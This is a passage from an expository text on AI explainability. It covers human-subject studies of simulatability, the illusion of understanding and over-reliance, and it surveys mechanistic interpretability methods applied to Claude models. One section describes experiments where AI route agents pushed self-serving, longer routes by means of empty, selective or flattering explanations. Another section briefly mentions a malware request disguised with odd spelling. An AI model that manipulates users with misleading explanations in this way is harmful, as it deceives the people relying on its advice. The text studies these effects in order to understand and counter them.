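*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people who can predict a model's output are also better at noticing its mistakes. In the first experiment, 1,250 people recruited online estimated the prices of apartments in New York City. Some saw a model that used only floor area and the number of bathrooms, and others saw one that used eight features. Both models were linear, meaning they multiplied each feature by a fixed amount and added up the results. For each model, half the people could see these amounts, and half saw only the inputs and outputs. A fifth group had no model.

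After a training phase with ten apartments, each person saw twelve more. People with a model first guessed what it would predict, then saw its prediction and estimated the price themselves. For the apartments used to compare the groups, the two models made the same predictions after rounding, so only the presentation differed.

As expected, people who could see the workings of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions. Seeing the workings of the eight-feature model didn't help, and that group made the largest errors. But people with the transparent two-feature model followed its predictions no more closely than people with the eight-feature black box. Following the model more closely would have helped them on ordinary apartments, where it was more accurate than they were.

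The last apartment was invented, with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overestimated the price. Anyone who could see the model's workings could calculate that the second and third bathrooms had added $700,000. Yet people who saw the workings corrected the prediction less than those who saw a black box. For a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the groups did not differ significantly in how far they departed from the model's prediction.

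A second experiment with 750 new people and prices a tenth as high had much the same results. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers on the screen distracted people from the odd layout of the apartment. In a third experiment, people estimated every price before they saw the model, and those with a transparent model corrected its mistakes better than their counterparts in the first two experiments. In a fourth, some people also saw a note pointing out the unusual apartments, and the disadvantage of transparency almost disappeared.

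These results show that people can predict a model's output and still miss its errors. They could calculate the model's prediction from the amounts on the screen, but to see that it was wrong, they had to think about apartments. The finding that transparency makes errors harder to catch is less general, since it depends heavily on one invented apartment and on how the screen presented the model.

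### Explaining a system in one's own words

Ana might also show what she understands by explaining the lender's rule to someone else. Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2023) used this kind of task in *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making* with 30 people, nearly all without expert knowledge of algorithms. The participants explained an algorithm that Austria's public employment agency had planned to use to sort job-seekers by their chances of finding work. The algorithm compares each person with a reference group of young men with secondary education, adds or subtracts points for features such as age, education and care duties, and converts the total into a percentage.

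Everyone saw the same flowchart of the process. Ten people read the explanation as text, ten heard it in conversation with a researcher, and ten clicked through an interactive version. They then estimated the chances of three job-seekers and explained how the algorithm would handle a fourth. Finally, they said why it gave a man without care duties a higher score than a similar woman with them.

Schmude and colleagues classified the answers using a framework from education research that divides understanding into six facets: explaining, interpreting, applying, taking perspective, empathizing and reflecting on oneself. The format had a limited effect on which facets appeared. People who read the text had more difficulties, and some said there was too much text. People in the conversation group spoke more, and they interpreted, empathized or reflected more often. All 30 participants could say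 whether they thought a decision was fair, but those who had struggled with the explanation gave less detailed reasons.

The differences between formats may be due to the people in each group. Participants in the conversation group were about 50 years old on average, compared with 33 in the text group and 34 in the interactive group, and they included three of the five people who worked in employment services. Some of the facets can also appear in an answer that shows little grasp of the algorithm. For example, a job-seeker may speak with feeling about unemployment but be wrong about how the score works. Schmude and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis sometimes did not clearly separate understanding the algorithm from understanding the employment system. These interviews can reveal misunderstandings that a prediction test would miss, but they are less suited to measuring which format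 works best.

### How much an explanation could improve a decision

When an explanation doesn't improve people's decisions, the explanation may be bad, people may be using it badly, or there may have been little left to improve. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose a way to tell these apart. They start from an ideal decision-maker who knows how likely each outcome is given any information she receives, and always chooses the action with the highest expected payoff. If she receives information V, her average payoff is

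R<sub>V</sub> = E<sub>v</sub>[ max<sub>a</sub> E( u(a, s) | V = v ) ]

where a is her action, s is the true state of affairs, and u(a, s) is the payoff from that action in that state. Three differences then measure the value of an explanation:

- **Theoretic value:** R<sub>X</sub> − R<sub>∅</sub>. This is what the ideal decision-maker gains from all the features of a case, X, compared with knowing only how common each outcome is.
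- **Human-complementary value:** R<sub>X</sub> − R<sub>H</sub>. Here R<sub>H</sub> is the best payoff obtainable from people's own decisions without the explanation, so the difference is what they have not yet extracted from the case.
- **Behavioural value:** B<sub>with</sub> − B<sub>without</sub>. This is the change in people's actual average payoff when they receive the explanation.

Suppose an adviser has to tell 100 customers whether the lender will approve them, and it will approve exactly half. Without looking at the files, she would get 50 right. An ideal adviser with the files would get all 100 right, so the theoretic value is 50 percentage points. If real advisers already get 90 right, an explanation can add at most 10 points. An explanation that raises their score to 92 has a behavioural value of 2 points, which is small compared with 50 but is a fifth of the 10 points they could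 still gain.

Guo and colleagues used these measures to reanalyse two experiments. In the first, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. They did this poorly on their own, capturing only about a fifth of the theoretic value. LIME heatmaps raised their accuracy by 10 points, and similar example reviews raised it by 8. In the second experiment, people judged whether reviews of books and beers were positive. Four kinds of explanation changed their accuracy by −2 to +1 points. The explanations contained almost no useful information beyond what people's own judgements already captured, so Guo and colleagues argue that checking for this beforehand would have predicted the result.

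The hotel experiment also tested heatmaps that highlighted words at random. These raised accuracy by 7 points, compared with 10 for LIME, and the confidence intervals overlap. Most of LIME's improvement may therefore have had nothing to do with which words it chose. Highlighting might, for example, have made people read more carefully. A researcher who had compared LIME only with no explanation would have credited LIME with all 10 points.

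This method measures the value of an explanation for a particular decision, not how much a person understands. Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation computed only from the input and the model's output has no value to an ideal decision-maker who already has both, because she knows how the features relate to the outcome. Ana lacks this knowledge about the lender. An explanation could teach it to her, so the proof doesn't rule out explanations helping people who reason well.

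### Language models as test subjects

The human experiments above date from 2018 to 2023, and those on prediction used small classifiers, image models or linear formulas. We can't infer from them how well people can predict the much larger models of 2026. Some recent work on simulatability replaces the people in the tests with other models, which are cheaper and faster. For example, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains a second model to predict the first model's outputs with the help of explanations, and uses the second model's success to estimate how useful the explanations would be to people. The justification is that earlier research found that such scores correlate positively with human judgements of usefulness.

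*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) argues that large language models can bypass the explanations in tests like these. A language model might, for instance, work out the likely output from the input alone, and its score would then not measure whether the explanation helped. Even if a language model uses the explanation, a person may not be able to. A language model can read a hundred feature weights without tiring or forgetting the first, so its success would not show that Ana could do the same. The paper also reports that Limpijankit and colleagues extended counterfactual simulation to longer generated texts in 2025, and found that explanations helped more on tasks that require skill than on tasks that require knowledge.

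### Prediction without understanding

People can also predict a model's outputs without using the explanation. Someone who watches a barometer can predict storms without knowing what causes them, and a loan broker who has seen thousands of applications might predict a lender's decisions by comparing new applications with earlier ones. Critics can therefore object that simulatability tests, which score people on such predictions, don't measure understanding at all.

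Better tests can deal with part of this objection. If someone forces the barometer's needle down by hand, no storm follows, and a person who understands the weather will expect this. Researchers can similarly alter a model's inputs so that familiar patterns no longer hold. For example, the broker may have noticed that successful applicants tend to be older, and so rely on age when the lender considers only income, debt and time in the job. Unusual combinations of age and income would reveal her mistake. Researchers can also ask people to explain their predictions, which makes lucky guesses easier to detect.

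A person could still pass all of these tests by running the network on each altered application, like the engineer who could answer every what-if question about Ana. To measure what people have learned, researchers have to take the computer away, as Colin and colleagues took away the heatmaps. People who do understand may then still score low because they forget a detail or make an arithmetic mistake. Some of the students in Hase and Bansal's forward test said they found it hard to remember what they had learned from the examples.

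If Ana could correctly predict the effect of any change to income, debt or time in the job, without a computer, it would be odd to deny that she understood how the lender decides. She might still know nothing about the network's hidden units. An engineer who has to repair the network needs to know about them, and a researcher could test that knowledge by breaking one and asking the engineer to find the fault.

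## Why do people believe they understand a system when they do not?

People are often surprised to find that they can't predict what a system will do, because they felt that they understood it. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009), a paper in the philosophy of science, separates understanding from the sense of understanding and argues that people often have one without the other, possibly even in science. The sense of understanding can itself keep people from inquiring further. If Ana feels that she understands how the lender decides, she has no reason to ask another question, and a loan officer who feels that they understand the model has less reason to check its next recommendation.

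### The illusion of explanatory depth

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this kind of overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener. They then wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four items, answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. When they rated their understanding again, their ratings were lower than at first.

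Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, replicated the illusion for devices in three preregistered studies with 607 people. Rozenblit and Keil found that people overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta, so general overconfidence doesn't fully explain the illusion.

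*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) lists four causes that Rozenblit and Keil proposed. People overestimate how much they will remember of what they have seen. They can name a system's main parts, and mistake this for knowing how the parts work. They don't know what a complete explanation would look like, so it is harder for them to tell whether they have given one than whether they have named the capital of France. And they rarely practise explaining complicated things. Ana's case fits the second cause well. She knows the words "income" and "debt" and that the lender considers both, so the rule that combines them may seem familiar too.

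*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people may also confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing its mechanism, since "How does this work?" can mean either. Another possible cause, according to *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, is that people feel they already know what they could easily get from a search engine or an AI system.

People are more likely to notice the illusion when they have to explain how something works than when they have to justify their opinion of it. Kling's *The Illusion of Explanatory Depth* quotes a summary of experiments by Philip Fernbach and colleagues on political policies. People who had to explain in detail how a policy would work became less sure that they understood it, and their attitudes became more moderate. This did not happen when people listed their reasons for supporting or opposing the policy.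 By analogy, a loan officer who lists good reasons for refusing Ana may stay confident that she understands the model, because she can give those reasons without knowing how the model reached its decision.

But people can lose confidence even when they haven't found a particular gap in their knowledge. Meyers (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, reports that explaining an unrelated phenomenon also exposes the illusion of understanding. Asking people to explain something may therefore make them more modest about a system without teaching them anything about it.

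### The illusion in explanations of AI

Chromik and colleagues looked for the illusion in people who read feature attributions. Participants played private lenders on a fictional website for personal loans. A random forest estimated each borrower's risk of default from seven features, and a table showed 16 loan requests at a time. The shading of each cell represented a Shapley value, red if the feature raised the estimated risk and blue if it lowered it. Participants could also invent a borrower and see the model's prediction.

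Forty people took part with a moderator on a video call, and 107 worked alone online. The online group first spent five minutes studying predictions without explanations. Everyone then explored the explanations for up to ten minutes, wrote 50 to 100 words about how the model behaved, answered eight multiple-choice questions about its predictions, and saw the correct answers. They rated their understanding from 1 to 7 after each stage. A rating of 4 meant they thought they knew the relative importance of the features, and a rating of 7 meant they thought they also knew the effects of particular values and how features might interact.

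| Average rating of own understanding | With a moderator | Online |
|---|---|---|
| After predictions without explanations | no such stage | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing their own account | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After the test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The people with a moderator answered an average of 2.85 of the eight questions correctly, and the online group 2.66. Guessing would have produced an average of 1.86, so both groups had learned a little. In the moderated group, 63 per cent lowered their ratings between exploring the explanations and seeing their results, as did 72 per cent of the online group.

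This is good evidence that people overrated their understanding, but weaker evidence that the explanations caused them to. The online group rated their understanding at 4.33 before seeing any explanations, and that rating rose by only 0.42 after they saw the Shapley values. Everyone saw explanations before the test, so the experiment can't show whether people would have been less overconfident without them. Writing an account, the step that exposed the illusion in Rozenblit and Keil's experiments, lowered ratings significantly only in the group with a moderator. That group spent about 11 minutes writing, compared with 7 minutes for the online group.

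The online group's ratings dropped sharply when they learned their scores, as most people's would on hearing that they had got five or six questions out of eight wrong. It is more surprising that they had not noticed how badly they were doing by themselves. Their average rating had not changed after they made the eight predictions, most of them wrong. Ana is in a worse position, because nobody will ever show her the correct answers.

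People with technical training can also overestimate how well they understand a system. Chromik and colleagues cite a study by Kaur and colleagues of data scientists and machine learning engineers using interpretability tools. The participants took the tools' visual explanations at face value and failed to use them effectively to find problems with the data or the model.

Explanations in ordinary language can mislead too. *The Illusion of Competence* (2024) studied AI systems that answer questions about pictures. The researchers manipulated some of the system's input and asked people to judge what it was capable of, with and without explanations. Even in this simple case, people had difficulty building an accurate mental model of the system from the explanations.

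*Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) compares four kinds of explanation: a description of the model's architecture, feature importance, counterfactuals, and a picture of the decision surface, which shows how the output varies with the input. How easy people found an explanation corresponded to how well they understood the information it stated. Both were high for the picture and low for the architecture description. The feeling of understanding therefore has some basis, but people go wrong when they draw conclusions about things the explanation doesn't specify.

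Ana made this kind of mistake. She is right about what her letter states, but she wrongly believes that years in a job, which it leaves out, don't count. The participants in this study would have been less satisfied with her letter, though. They found counterfactuals harder to understand than feature importance or the picture, and not detailed enough, although many researchers praise counterfactuals for their simplicity.

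### Why satisfaction is a poor guide

If people can't tell how well they understand a system, developers shouldn't choose explanations by asking users which ones they like. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested this method with photographs of 24 plates of food. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients on each plate, and was right 75 per cent of the time. It explained its judgments for half the plates by showing four photographs of plates it had identified as similar, and for the other half by listing the ingredients it had recognized.

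In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answer. Buçinca and colleagues call this a proxy task because it stands in for the decision the system is supposed to help with. In the other experiment, 102 people made the decision themselves. Of these, 65 received the AI's recommendation with explanations, 19 received the recommendation alone, and 18 had no help.

| | Example photographs | Lists of ingredients |
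|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions of the AI's answer | 64% | 64% |
| Preferred by people who predicted | 62% | 38% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Preferred by people who decided | 37% | 63% |

People who made decisions caught the AI's errors more often with the example photographs, but they preferred the lists and trusted them more. The prediction scores did not show this difference. A developer who relied on a survey would have chosen the lists after asking these people, but the photographs after asking the group that made predictions.

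Buçinca and colleagues think the reason is mental effort. People who have to predict the AI's answer must study the explanation, while people who make their own decision can ignore it and follow the recommendation. People in the prediction experiment rated the lists as more demanding. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that people making decisions avoided that effort, and may even have taken the lists' difficulty as a sign that the AI was competent. They did not test this idea directly. The results also don't show that prediction tests fail to measure understanding, because a person can understand a model and still not bother to use what she knows.

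### From false understanding to over-reliance

Over-reliance means accepting a system's advice when it is wrong. A false sense of understanding encourages over-reliance because checking the advice seems unnecessary. In Buçinca and colleagues' second experiment, people who saw explanations reported understanding the recommendations better than those who didn't (3.84 versus 3.67 on a five-point scale) and trusting the AI more (3.56 versus 3.17).

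Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's advice, whether or not the advice was right. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, a 2025 review, similarly reports that explanations consisting of rules or examples often increased people's reliance on the AI even when it was wrong, and that neither kind significantly improved their performance.

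Over-reliance can be hard to see in overall scores. Suppose a person has to choose between two answers, so that rejecting the advice means giving the opposite answer. Her accuracy is

accuracy = p·a + (1 − p)(1 − b)

where p is the share of cases in which the advice is right, a is the probability that she accepts right advice, and b is the probability that she accepts wrong advice. If an explanation raises both a and b by the same amount d, her accuracy changes by d(2p − 1). This is positive whenever the advice is right more than half the time. An explanation can therefore improve her score while making her no better at telling good advice from bad, and worse at catching errors.

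This affects how we should read another result from Buçinca and colleagues, in which people got 68 per cent of the answers right with the recommendation alone and 74 per cent with explanations as well. The AI was right 75 per cent of the time, so a person who simply copied it would have scored 75 per cent. At that accuracy, explanations would produce the whole gain if they made people 12 percentage points more likely to accept any advice, right or wrong. Only 19 people in the comparison had no explanations, although Buçinca and colleagues got the same main results when they repeated the experiment.

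*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) describes a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) that covered 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two did better alone. In one case, people scored 55 per cent by themselves, the AI scored 73 per cent, and the two together scored 69 per cent.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) is a later version by the same researchers that updates itself and covers only generative AI. It combines 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by about half a standard deviation (0.53, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61). In the 171 results that also included AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by about a third of a standard deviation (0.35, interval 0.18 to 0.52).

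Vaccaro and colleagues also found that people gained more from AI in experiments where it explained its output (p = 0.002). This is the most recent evidence in favour of explanations, but it doesn't show that they reduce over-reliance. The gain is relative to people working alone, and people who defer to an AI that is better than they are will improve whether or not they understand it. Vaccaro and colleagues don't report a similar benefit when they compare people and AI working together with whichever does better alone. They treat the finding as exploratory because the experiments with explanations may differ from the others in other ways, and because they did not correct for multiple comparisons. AI agents also selected the papers and extracted the results, and humans checked only 30 papers at each stage.

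### Explanations that mislead by accident or design

Developers can produce misleading explanations while trying to write helpful ones. *Policy alone is probably not the solution* (2025) reports an experiment in which developers had to write explanations for end users under a policy that required the explanations to be clear and accessible. The researchers judged that people without machine learning expertise probably could not understand 88 per cent of them. Some contained raw pixel values or unlabelled SHAP outputs, and some were technically wrong because the developers had misused the software.

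*Explainability pitfalls* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2024) describes an experiment suggesting that unreadable explanations can mislead people into thinking they have understood. People watched videos of three robots crossing a field of rolling boulders and lava to fetch food. The robots took identical actions, but one gave reasons in ordinary language, one only announced its actions, and one displayed unlabelled numbers. The numbers were estimates of how good each possible action was, and did not show why one action was better than another.

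People with a background in AI couldn't fully follow the numbers but associated them with logical thinking, and many expected to be able to use them later. People without that background took the robot to be intelligent because they couldn't understand it. The researchers had included the numbers as a baseline and did not expect them to increase trust. The second group's reaction shows that people can trust a system too much without believing they understand it.

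Ehsan and Riedl use the term "placebic" for explanations that contain no justification for the output, and note that designers can use them deliberately to gain trust. In *Rethinking Explainable AI*, Masters, Gallagher and colleagues (2025) tested explanations they describe as essentially meaningless. Fifty people chose a driving route from a map that showed how long each route took. An AI agent then recommended a route that served its own goals and was usually longer, and the participants chose again.

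Forty-four of the 50 participants changed their choice at least once. The two most persuasive agents each succeeded more than 43 per cent of the time. One produced a long text about matters such as traffic signals and topography, which was truthful but contained no new information. The other compared its route only with slower ones. An agent that talked about formulas succeeded 15 per cent of the time, and one that flattered people 18 per cent. At the end, 88 per cent of participants said they would install one of the agents in their car.

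That explanation was more selective than empty, because the slower routes it used for comparison were real. It exploited the preference for contrast that Miller found in everyday explanation. Masters and colleagues also tested an agent that made a bad recommendation with no explicit explanation, only a plain table ranking the routes by speed. This agent changed people's minds only 10.7 per cent of the time. The table may account for part of the difference, because it made the bad recommendation easy to spot. The stakes were also low, since nobody had to drive the longer route.

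*When Explanations Deceive* (Tekkesinoglu, 2026) distinguishes unintentional deception, which comes from a method's limits or human bias, from intentional deception by fabrication, concealment or manipulation. Between them is a grey area where people know a method's limits and ignore or exploit them. Every sentence in the letters Ana's lender sends about income is true, but the lender would still be in this area if it learned that applicants misread the letters and kept sending them because they led to fewer complaints.

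### When explanations help people catch errors

Some explanations expose mistakes much better than others, as the example photographs in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment show. In one case, the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce. Anyone who compared the plate with the AI's four example photographs could see the problem. People given a list of ingredients instead had to think about what each ingredient contributed and whether it was really on the plate. An explanation is more likely to reduce over-reliance if using it to check the answer takes less effort than working out the answer from scratch. This comparison was between two kinds of explanation, so it doesn't show that the photographs were better than no explanation.

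Suppose a lender's software misreads Ana's income as 3.5 instead of 35 and refuses her a loan. A loan officer who sees "income: 3.5" next to a copy of her payslip can spot the error in seconds. A chart showing that income counted heavily against her wouldn't reveal the error, and might make the refusal look more reasonable.

People can also make better use of an AI's recommendation if they reach their own answer first, without any change to the explanation. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Green and Chen in which people made the best decisions when they had to reach a preliminary answer before seeing the AI's. Anyone whose answer differed then had a reason to examine the recommendation. Similarly, in Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' third experiment, people who had estimated an apartment's price in advance were better at correcting a transparent model's mistakes.

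Explanations can also help more when people are bad at a task on their own, as they were at spotting deceptive hotel reviews. Guo and colleagues recommend first testing people without explanations, then choosing explanations that supply the information those people fail to use.

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) proposes abandoning post hoc explanation as a way to build users' trust. It cites a study by Hoffman of 34 XAI systems from 2019 to 2021, most of which gave users little help in making sense of the AI. It proposes that qualified experts instead verify a system's outputs against established knowledge and real outcomes. This would protect people from explanations that merely sound convincing. But explanation and verification can work together. The food photographs were useful because they helped people verify the AI's answers. Verification by outcomes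 also has a limit in lending, because the lender can find out whether the people it approved repaid their loans, but not whether Ana, whom it refused, would have repaid hers.

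## Does studying a neural network's internals produce understanding?

A lender can check its model's answers against outcomes without learning how the model reached them. Mechanistic interpretability is the most direct attempt to learn how. Researchers in this field examine a network's internals and try to describe its computation in terms that people can follow. Developers need such a description too. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, a summary of two papers from 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, write that they don't understand how models do most of what they do.

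The lender's tiny network was easy to read because each of its three hidden units had an obvious meaning, such as "two or more years in the job". A unit in a language model typically responds to several unrelated things. Researchers think one reason is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has units and spreads each concept over many of them. Researchers therefore have to find parts that are easier to interpret before they can study how those parts work together.

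### From activations to features

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it keeps a long list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to. Attention layers move information from one token to another. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process the information at a single token, using many units. The numbers the network computes along the way are called its activations.

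To decode them, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, train a second network called a cross-layer transcoder. It learns to reproduce the output of the MLP layers from features, which are components that people can often name. If x<sup>ℓ</sup> is the list of numbers at layer ℓ, the transcoder computes

a<sup>ℓ</sup> = JumpReLU(W<sub>enc</sub><sup>ℓ</sup> x<sup>ℓ</sup>)

ŷ<sup>ℓ</sup> = Σ<sub>k ≤ ℓ</sub> W<sub>dec</sub><sup>k→ℓ</sup> a<sup>k</sup>

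The first line gives the activity of each feature, and JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. The second line adds up the contributions of active features in this layer and earlier ones to approximate the MLP layer's real output. Training reduces both the squared error of this approximation and a penalty for having many features active at once. Without the penalty, the features could be as hard to read as the original units. An older method, the sparse autoencoder, uses a similar penalty but reconstructs the activations it is given instead of predicting a layer's output from them.

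The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight model at the time, had 30 million features. On average, 235 were active at each token, and the reconstruction error was about 22 per cent.

Researchers name a feature by reading passages in which it is active and looking at the words it makes more likely. They can get this wrong even in simple cases. Ameisen and colleagues thought one feature stood for sums ending in 5, but it responded to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. They found the mistake because they could test the feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. Nobody can list every request a model might refuse, so a wrong name for a feature involved in refusals would be much harder to detect.

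### From features to an attribution graph

The next step is to put the transcoder in place of the MLP layers, which produces a replacement model. For a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues then make two adjustments. They add an error term wherever the replacement differs from the original, and they fix the attention layers' behaviour as it was when the original model processed the prompt. After this, the input to each feature is a simple sum. A source feature s with activity a<sub>s</sub> contributes

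A<sub>s→t</sub> = a<sub>s</sub> w<sub>s→t</sub>

to a target feature t, where w<sub>s→t</sub> is the strength of the connection. An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows that lead from the words of the prompt, through the features, to the output.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature promoting the word "Austin" becomes active when its input exceeds 2.5. It receives 3 from features for Texas, 2 from features for capital cities and −1 from others, a total of 4. Without the Texas features the total would be 1, so the graph predicts that removing them would leave the "Austin" feature inactive.

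Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows, so researchers delete the parts with the least influence on the output. Ameisen and colleagues report how these deletions affected the graph for one prompt, in which the model completed an acronym. The completeness score is roughly the share of the important inputs that the remaining features account for.

| Nodes kept | Completeness score |
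|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

A person could take in the smallest of these graphs fairly quickly, but it leaves out much of the computation. Researchers simplify the graphs further by grouping related features by hand, because none of the automatic methods that Ameisen and colleagues tried worked well enough.

### Testing a graph on the original model

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one example, the model correctly answered "Austin" when completing a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph contained both a two-step route, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to its capital, and a memorized link between the two cities.

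Lindsey and colleagues then intervened on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became less active, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model output other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, which they had found using a prompt about Oakland, the model output "Sacramento". These results are strong evidence that the model used an intermediate step involving the state, and they are the kind of evidence that Woodward's account of causation requires.

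Another case study, in *Circuit Tracing*, examines how a model adds 36 and 59. In the graph, one path estimates the rough size of the answer and another works out its last digit, which isn't the method the model describes when asked how it added the numbers. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, as if it had kept the rough size and added 9 to 9 for the last digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing the final 9 should have produced 92, but the model answered 91. The graph showed the two paths correctly, but it didn't predict every result.

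These tests could also be stricter. Researchers usually alter whole groups of features, check only whether the effects go in the expected direction, and choose the layers where the intervention has the largest effect. Some agreement between graph and model is automatic because the procedure holds part of the network fixed, so Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the model's final answer.

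### Why most prompts gave no satisfying account

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the published examples from these successes, and even in those examples they describe only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

Many failures come from the attention layers, because the method records which information they moved but not why. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. According to the graph, the model answered B because a feature marked B as the correct option. The graph did little to explain the answer, because it didn't show how the model determined that 1945 was correct.

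In other cases, the transcoder lacks the necessary features. When someone disguised a request for malware with odd spelling and capital letters, error terms made up almost the whole graph for that part of the prompt, and nobody could trace why the model refused. The graphs also leave out inactive features, even though a model may give a false answer because something suppressed its "can't answer" features.

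Features can also be too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that the model completed with the word "during", and found no feature that was active for all of them. Larger transcoders, which capture more of the computation, tended to make this problem worse.

The work also takes a lot of computation and time. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a transcoder with 5 million features for a model with 9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) would take about 3,800 hours on one high-end chip. When the method works, a trained researcher can often spot the main mechanisms within ten minutes and usually has the overall picture in one to two hours, though testing it can take longer.

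### The replacement model as a surrogate

A replacement model is a surrogate, so the doubts about surrogates apply to it too. Ameisen and colleagues measured how often replacements for a small 18-layer model gave the same most likely next token as the original. To exclude easy cases, they used prompts that the original completed correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence. The best replacement matched the original half the time. This figure is for the small model, not Claude 3.5 Haiku.

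With the error terms added, the two models match perfectly on a given prompt. This is no evidence that they work in the same way, because the error terms cancel every difference between them. Ana's narrowest LIME surrogate also matched the lender perfectly without explaining anything.

To compare mechanisms, Ameisen and colleagues made the same small changes inside both models and measured the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean identical directions), but the differences grew considerably over later layers. In another test, the graph's estimates of how strongly features influenced each other had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effects of switching features off in the original model. A graph is therefore a reasonable source of hypotheses, but a researcher has to test each one.

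Interpretability researchers are still in a better position than LIME users because they can test a claimed intermediate step on the model they want to explain, whereas LIME compares only outputs. The error terms also show roughly how much of the computation remains unexplained. If transcoders are idealizations, they include some of the warnings missing from Ana's LIME explanation.

### Finding unspoken words inside a model

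Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, take a different approach. They don't try to map a whole computation. They look for words that a model is in a position to say, whether or not it goes on to say them. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change at one layer would affect the final layer:

J<sub>ℓ</sub> = E[ ∂h<sub>final, t′</sub> / ∂h<sub>ℓ, t</sub> ]

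Here h<sub>ℓ, t</sub> is the list of numbers at layer ℓ and token t, and t′ is the same token or a later one. E is an average over tokens and 1,000 prompts. Multiplying a layer's activations by J<sub>ℓ</sub> and then applying the model's usual last step for choosing words gives a ranked list of words.

Gurnee and colleagues tried this mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the model had to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the word "spider" appeared in the lens, though it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 prompts of this kind, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. A separate article, *J-Space*, describes a small reproduction on an open model.

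These representations account for at most 10 per cent of the variance in the network's activations, but they matter a great deal for some tasks. In a further experiment, Gurnee and colleagues represented each unspoken step without using the lens, then split the result into a part that the lens could detect and the remainder. Swapping the detectable part changed the answer as intended in 61 per cent of cases, compared with 28 per cent for the remainder, even though the remainder contained most of the variance.

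The lens can mislead a reader in two ways. First, it may show a word that plays no part in the task. Given a passage in Spanish, the model named a famous author in that language in one task and simply continued the text in another, and "Spanish" appeared in the lens both times. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" changed the author from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the model still continued the passage in Spanish. Second, the lens may omit a concept that affects the output. When the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines at about the right place although no numbers appeared in the lens.

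The lens also simplifies the network by replacing all the later layers with one linear map. Unlike LIME's linear model, this map is an average over many contexts, which makes the lens more general but unable to show how a particular prompt led to a particular answer. In its basic form, the lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token. Anthropic notes that the representations the lens finds are not involved in most of what a language model does, such as speaking fluently and recalling simple facts.

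### Who understands the model?

Someone who has studied the Dallas graph understands why the model gave one answer. This explanation is local, as Ameisen and colleagues say. Their long-term goal is a set of interpretable parts and connections that hold for every input, and they say their graphs fall short of it.

The lender's network shows why the difference matters. If an engineer forces Ana's first hidden unit, the one for two years in a job, from 0 to 1, the decision will not change, because the total is then 1 and approval requires 2. That result is correct for Ana, but the engineer would be wrong to conclude that the unit is unimportant in the model. For an applicant who is like Ana but earns 40 instead of 35, the second unit is already active, so the same intervention produces an approval.

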